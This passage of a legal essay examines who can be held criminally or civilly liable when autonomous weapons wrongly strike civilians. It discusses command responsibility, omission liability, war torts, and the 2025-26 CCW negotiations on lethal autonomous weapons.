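Spadaro's main objection, which would hold even if supervision were perfect, is that control over a weapon is different in kind from authority over a person. The *Bemba* judges listed ten signs of effective control. Some make no sense for a machine, such as the power to promote or discipline troops and whether the leader represents the ideology of their movement. Others do, such as the power to withdraw forces from the battlefield, but a commander can also withdraw a howitzer, and that doesn't make it a subordinate.

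Her objection also applies to Buchan and Tsagourias's rival theory. The technical control they describe is real and may matter a great deal in court, but a commander who sets a weapon's target, watches it and can call it back looks more like its user than its superior. A prosecutor could then charge him directly, and would have to prove the same state of mind as for any other perpetrator.

### The human subordinate

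Spadaro accepts a more conventional use of command responsibility, in which the subordinate is the person who operates the weapon. If an operator deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against a village, and his commander knows and does nothing, the weapon's autonomy does not affect the commander's guilt. The commander may also be liable if he learns of the crime only afterwards and fails to report the operator. The same rule applies to a programmer's superior, provided the programmer has committed a war crime.

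Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. An operator who did not foresee the strike on the bus has committed no crime, so his commander had none to prevent, however careless the commander was. The "should have known" test lowers the standard only for the commander. At the ICC, a commander's negligence therefore matters only if the operator acted with intent or was nearly certain of the result.

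A first malfunction does not necessarily solve this problem. Spadaro writes that it puts both superior and subordinate on notice, and that the superior may then have to order the weapon to stand down. But she also specifies that the subordinate must act with the required mental state, and an operator who has heard about one error usually knows only that another is possible. If he launches anyway, he may be only reckless. The warning could therefore make the commander liable in a court that follows *Galić*, but not at the ICC.

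### Failing to stop an attack under way

Another argument does not require a subordinate. Bo (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that a person who fails to stop an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, despite being able to, may be guilty as a direct perpetrator through commission by omission. The Asser Institute (2023) illustrates the idea with someone who could easily save a drowning person and chooses not to. A lifeguard is the clearest case, because he has a legal duty to act that a passing stranger may not have.

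Bo finds a weapon operator's duty to act in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Lawyers dispute whether this rule binds individuals directly, but most states have written it into their own laws or military manuals. Breaking the rule is not in itself a war crime, and Bo uses it only to establish that the operator had to act.

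Many legal systems also impose a duty on anyone in charge of a dangerous thing. This makes her argument fit autonomous weapons better than command responsibility does. Spadaro's point that a weapon is a thing defeats the comparison between weapons and soldiers, but it is no objection to a duty that covers dangerous things.

The operator must also have been able to stop the attack, which requires a working link, enough time and enough information to see what is happening. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems (2023)*, Bo treats the ability to supervise, intervene and stop as a precondition of liability for failing to stop an attack, in at least some situations. If an army fielded a weapon with no means of recall, the operator would lack that ability, and prosecutors would have to base their case on the decision to launch.

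If these conditions are met, the operator's state of mind may be easier to prove than it was at launch, when he knew at most that the weapon sometimes made mistakes. If he then watches it turn towards what he recognises as a bus, he knows about this particular strike. He may be virtually certain that civilians will die, which would satisfy even the ICC's standard of intent. If he trusts the weapon and never looks closely at the screen, he does not gain this knowledge.

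The remaining difficulty is how the law defines the crime. Bo explains in Opinio Juris that commission by omission seems to apply only to crimes of result, which require a particular outcome. A person can cause a death, for example, by shooting someone or by letting him drown. The First Protocol's crime of attacking civilians is a crime of result because it requires death or serious injury, so a failure to stop the weapon can fit its definition.

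The Rome Statute's version is a crime of conduct, which consists of "directing" an attack. It is harder to say that a person directs an attack by not pressing an abort button. The Protocol also obliges states to suppress breaches that result from a failure to act under a duty. The Rome Statute has no such general rule. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect of the deletion. Bo cites Knut Dörmann's view that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only if it shows an intent to attack civilians.

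This problem may be avoidable when the operator launched the weapon himself. If Gaeta is right that "directing" an attack covers every stage of the decision to attack, it could include the operator's decision to let the weapon continue after he has seen the bus. The ICC would then be judging one continuous act. The argument would not apply to a supervisor who took over monitoring the weapon after the launch.

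### The bus before and after a first error

Suppose the operator in the bus example launches the weapon near a road. His commander has authority over him but did not order the launch. At first nobody has reported an error, but both men later read a report that an identical weapon has hit a bus. The table is based on three assumptions: the commander is liable only if the operator committed a crime, the operator did not foresee the danger before the report, and the national court recognizes crimes by omission.

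| | ICC | National court that follows the First Protocol and the Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, before the report | Not liable: the operator committed no crime | Not liable: there was no crime and no warning |
| Commander, after the report | Probably not liable: the operator foresaw only a risk | Liable if the operator was reckless, people were killed or seriously injured, and the commander took no reasonable measures |
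| Operator who recognises the bus in time to stop the attack, before or after the report | Uncertain: the crime consists in directing an attack | Liable if people are killed or seriously injured |
| Operator who sees only an unclear image and lets the attack continue, before the report | Not liable | Not liable if he sincerely trusts the weapon |
| Operator who sees only an unclear image and lets the attack continue, after the report | Probably not liable | Liable if he realises that it may be a bus, takes an unjustified risk, and people are killed or seriously injured |

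If Buchan and Tsagourias were right, the strike itself would count as the crime. The ICC could then convict the commander for failing to act before the report, if he should have discovered the defect and taken steps to prevent the strike.

The commander could also read the report and keep it from the operator. The operator would then launch the weapon without foreseeing the danger, and would commit no crime. Under the conventional reading, the commander could not be liable for failing to prevent a crime, although he alone knew of the danger. A prosecutor would have to charge him as a perpetrator instead. That might succeed under the *Galić* standard if he had ordered the launch, but it would be much harder if he had stayed silent while the operator followed standing orders.

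## Whether new law is needed

In 2015 Human Rights Watch argued for a ban on autonomous weapons because of the accountability gap. That argument is much weaker if existing law can close the gap, if using human soldiers leaves an equally large gap, or if a milder reform would be enough.

### The objection that existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, defended existing law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), his reply to a Human Rights Watch report. He wrote that a human must still decide how to program the weapon, and that anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. He added that a superior who knew or should have known of the programming and did nothing is accountable too. Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and former US Air Force lawyer, also considers existing law adequate in *Accountability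 and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016).

Schmitt's examples involve someone who made the weapon dangerous on purpose. Human Rights Watch never disputed those cases, and they do not show whether an operator who sincerely expected the weapon to attack only tanks could be held responsible.

The objection is stronger if it includes national offences other than war crimes. American military law punishes dereliction of duty through neglect, and its offence of negligent homicide requires only ordinary negligence. A court-martial could therefore convict an operator who launched the weapon without reading its test results. But the armed forces would have to prosecute one of their own members, and may prefer not to. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed at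 least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel explained that the label "war crime" usually applies to intentional acts.

### Human error as the yardstick

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, builds his case on errors that, like Kunduz, involved no autonomous weapon. His 2023 article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* prompted Bo's 2025 reply. Heller points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. He concludes that the gap left by autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist" with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because machines have no fear or anger and should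 misidentify fewer targets.

Whether autonomous weapons widen the accountability gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose human crews wrongly kill civilians in 10 strikes, two of them deliberate, and courts punish only those two, leaving eight unpunished. If autonomous weapons on the same missions wrongly kill civilians in five strikes, none of them deliberate, and nobody can be punished for any, the number of unpunished strikes falls from eight to five, but their share rises from 80% to 100%. On these invented figures, the weapons leave fewer victims without justice. A critic would have to argue that the share matters too, perhaps because people stop respecting a law that never leads to a conviction.

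Bo doubts that anyone can compare human and machine targeting errors, because there are no good statistics on the human ones. She also thinks the comparison separates people from machines, although they work together in war. Programmers choose what the software looks for, other workers label its training data, and officers act on its output. Some human mistakes are "forced errors", which earlier faults in the system made inevitable.

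Some errors are hard to classify as either human or machine. On 3 July 1988, for example, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The mistaken reports look like human error, but the ship's large tactical screens did not show altitude, and the investigators recommended that they should.

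Bo accepts that honest mistakes already go unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst feels pressured to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander relies on it. Bo expects prosecutors to turn to people who failed to supervise a system or who knowingly took risks. She also warns against convicting whoever was nearest to the accident. For example, investigations of flying accidents continued to focus on the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying.

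Bo's reply shows that Heller takes too much of the present law for granted. It does not show that autonomous weapons would widen the accountability gap, and much of her evidence concerns decision-support software such as Lavender rather than autonomous weapons. If states can reduce the gap by punishing reckless strikes, they can do so for artillery and piloted aircraft as well. Her argument therefore supports changing criminal law for all weapons more strongly than it supports banning autonomous ones.

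### Liability without a conviction

Non-criminal forms of liability for a death can compensate victims or deter careless conduct, although they are less suited than criminal punishment to condemning a person.

State responsibility does not generally depend on a guilty mind. The First Additional Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. If Gaeta is right that the strike is always the act of the weapon's user, the state cannot deny responsibility for it. The victims' government would still have to show that the strike broke the law, and in Jain's view a strike made by reasonable mistake does not. It would also have to be willing to bring a claim and find a court with jurisdiction over both states.

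Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. In a 1996 settlement, almost eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The payment may have given the Navy some reason to be careful, but it was not a condemnation of anyone, and the Navy had already decorated the captain for his period in command.

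Civil suits by the victims themselves were less successful. Human Rights Watch uses the Flight 655 cases to show how American immunities work. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but excludes claims arising from wartime combat, claims arising abroad and claims about discretionary policy decisions. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court applied the combat exception to the government and extended it to the companies that had built Aegis. The judges reasoned that Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make forces cautious in battle, and that it would make little sense to compensate only a few of a war's many innocent victims. They rejected both deterrence and compensation as reasons for liability in combat, so an American suit over the bus would probably achieve none of the three aims.

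Courts outside the United States may be more receptive to civil claims. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately shown that the compound was a military target. Such a judgment compensates victims and publicly declares that the state acted unlawfully. Human Rights Watch's account of civil law is therefore persuasive for the United States but not for every country.

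**No-fault compensation** would avoid the dispute over blame. The United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring proof that the manufacturer was negligent, and funds the payments with a tax on each dose. A similar fund could pay anyone whom an autonomous weapon wrongly injures. This would be the easiest route for victims if the payments were adequate. After Kunduz, the US military offered condolence payments of about $6,000 for each death, compared with $150,000 or $300,000 for each Iranian victim of Flight 655. A fund financed by general taxation, however, would deter very little and would not condemn anyone for the injury.

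Crootof proposes making states pay for **war torts**, which she defined in 2016 as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. She argued that states should be liable for such violations caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians. A 1972 convention provides a precedent outside war. It requires a state that launches a space object to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault.

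This approach can use statistical knowledge that criminal law cannot. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements will make four wrongful strikes, on average, in a campaign of 4,000 engagements. If the state had to pay $5 million for each, it would expect to pay $20 million, and halving the error rate would save it $10 million. A war-torts rule could therefore encourage better testing and design, even though nobody foresaw the particular strike. It would also provide compensation, but it would condemn less, especially in the 2022 version, because a state that pays for lawful attacks has not necessarily done wrong. A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and a state could reduce them by concealing strikes. The countries that own these weapons would also have to accept the rule.

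### Accountability in the Geneva talks

States at the CCW talks have mostly discussed how to keep humans responsible, rather than focusing on any of these liability schemes. In 2019 they endorsed a set of guiding principles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) records their agreement that human responsibility for the use of weapons "must be retained" because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

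Box V, the accountability section of the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, repeats the principle and adds that states "must ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their existing obligations, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. States "must" also have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL, and they "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training. Box V does not create a crime or specify the mental state that a court should require.

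Later drafts restored a demand that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A traceable system leaves a record that investigators can use to reconstruct what it did. The automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that delegates argued about these terms in the last week of talks. Pakistan said that individual accountability and effective investigation are impossible unless the system is traceable and explainable. Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms. It also wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations because it saw the paragraph as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the paragraph left each state free to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already required states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

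The United States opposed a different clause, which prohibited using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. It could accept the concepts, but not a new prohibition on conduct that existing rules covered.

The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a compromise text on 3 September. He told delegates that he had shortened the investigation paragraph to its essentials and reworded others to reflect differing national obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. He had also dropped a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three qualities, according to another transcript.

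The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the Chair said that the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December draft is therefore good evidence of what states were considering, but not of the exact words they adopted.

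Shortly before the text was adopted, Türkiye tried to limit the effect of those words. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not expand existing ones. On this reading, "must" refers only to duties that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, so it would not accept a duty that exists only there. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

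Campaigners wanted the reverse. In her 1 September statement for Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Docherty, the lead author of "Mind the Gap", urged delegates to adopt the draft or a stronger version. She asked them to keep the provisions on traceability and accountability, and said that negotiators should later prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch now supports a mixture of prohibitions and regulations. The ban it proposed in 2015 covered only weapons without meaningful human control, so its position has changed less than it seems. After the adoption, the organisation judged that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

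The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a similar position since 2021. It recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the organisation's president and the UN Secretary-General had renewed their call for states to conclude negotiations as soon as possible.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists more than 70 states that accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. But the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, and some refused to accept the word "negotiate". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the Review Conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument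 over the next two years. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing".

### What a prosecutor would gain

The December draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". States that obeyed this rule would not use weapons whose errors no reasonable person could foresee. For the remaining weapons, a prosecutor would still have to show that a particular person foresaw the danger or had enough warning. Other duties in the drafts could help prove this.

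| Duty | What it could prove | Whose defence it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Test the weapon in realistic simulations | How often it errs, and in what conditions | A commander who says that nothing suggested a defect |
| Train operators in its limitations | That the operator had learned it can confuse buses with tanks | An operator who says that the danger never occurred to him |
| Make the system traceable (2026 drafts) | What the weapon detected, and what its operator saw and when | An operator who says that he did not recognise the bus in time |
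| Investigate and report incidents | That news of an earlier error had reached other units | A commander who says that he had no warning about identical weapons |

The draft would also limit the duration and area of an operation and the number of engagements. Within these limits, an operator's general knowledge would be a better guide to the strikes that actually occur. Another provision would stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters through machine learning without human intervention. Otherwise, it might soon behave differently from the version the army had tested. Records could also help victims in civil cases like the one over Chora, which the Dutch state lost because it could not adequately justify the target.

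How much the prohibition achieves depends on what counts as anticipating an effect. If a commander had to anticipate every individual strike, the rule would exclude almost every weapon that chooses among targets. If a commander only had to know what kinds of error the weapon makes and how often, a weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements might be lawful, and its rare wrongful strikes would then be as hard to punish as before.

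Even perfect compliance with the draft would not change the definition of any crime. At the ICC, an operator who knew from his training that the weapon might hit a bus would still lack virtual certainty, and his commander would have had no crime to prevent. In a court that followed *Galić*, good test results might help the operator show that the risk was justified. If an army failed to test the weapon, the state would have broken its duty, but the responsible officer would not automatically be a war criminal. The state that launched the weapon would also hold most of the evidence, since the draft provides only for internal investigations.

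A binding instrument could go further. The CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines requires states to impose criminal penalties on people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in an armed conflict in violation of its rules. A protocol on autonomous weapons could contain a similar clause. If national courts interpreted "wilfully" as the judges did in *Galić*, the clause would cover an operator who recklessly launched a weapon outside the agreed limits and killed the passengers on the bus. The ICC could apply that standard only if its own law already allowed it or its member states amended the Rome Statute.
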